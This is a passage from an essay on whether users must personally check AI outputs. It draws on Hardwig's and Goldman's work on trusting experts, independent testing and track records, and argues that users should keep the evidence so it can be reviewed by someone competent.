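John Hardwig argued the opposite in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose a doctor has good reasons to believe that a patient's mole is harmless. If the patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has them, the patient has good reason to believe the mole is harmless, despite not having the doctor's evidence and perhaps not being able to understand it. Hardwig thought it could even be irrational for the patient to insist on judging the mole personally, because the patient's judgment would probably be worse.

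He pointed out that experts rely on each other in the same way. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If knowledge required personal checking, even these physicists would not have known their own result. That conclusion is hard to accept, which is a strong reason not to demand that every user be able to check every AI output.

But Hardwig's argument only works if the patient has good reasons to trust the doctor. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five places a novice could find such reasons, which were the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people who assess experts, signs of bias, and track records. He argued that agreement counts for less if the other experts would have agreed whether or not the first was right. For the same reason, a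 second chatbot's agreement counts for less if it has learned the same mistakes as the first.

A track record is probably the best of these for AI, because testers can put thousands of questions to a model and publish its score. A user who relies on the score depends on someone else's check, as Hardwig would allow. This works only if the testers are independent, they actually run the tests, and bad results reach users. The Post Office's arrangement failed because Fujitsu investigated its own system and subpostmasters could not see what it had done.

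Independent checking works better when many people receive the same output than when each person receives a different one. Suppose 10,000 people read the same false sentence in an encyclopedia, and 1 in 500 checks it. About 20 people discover the mistake, and one report is enough to correct it for everyone. Now suppose 10,000 people each ask an AI model about their own lease, and it gets 200 of them wrong. If people check at the same rate, the expected number of mistakes found is 200 / 500, or 0.4. Most likely nobody finds any, and anyone who did would correct only one answer.

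Better testing could reveal that the model misreads 2 percent of leases. That would help people decide whether to use it, but it would not identify the 200 tenants whose leases it misread. The US Supreme Court relied on similar general evidence when it reasoned that an approved breath-testing machine had probably read a driver's sample correctly. FDA's review of a medical device has the same limit, because it can establish that a program works well across a group of patients without anyone having examined the next patient.

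Defenders of individual checking can also argue that nobody knows beforehand who will need it. If suppliers keep the evidence open to everyone, a few sceptical people can check it on behalf of the rest, and suppliers have to take that possibility into account. But if each person leaves the checking to others, perhaps nobody does it. Election offices avoid this problem by making an audit somebody's job.

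Giving every user the time and training to judge medical or legal advice would be extremely expensive, and people with the least education would still be at a disadvantage. It costs far less to keep the evidence for one decision and let the affected person take it to someone competent. A tenant who can't judge an AI's reading of a lease can still show the lease to a housing adviser, provided the tenant has kept it and the AI has cited the clause.
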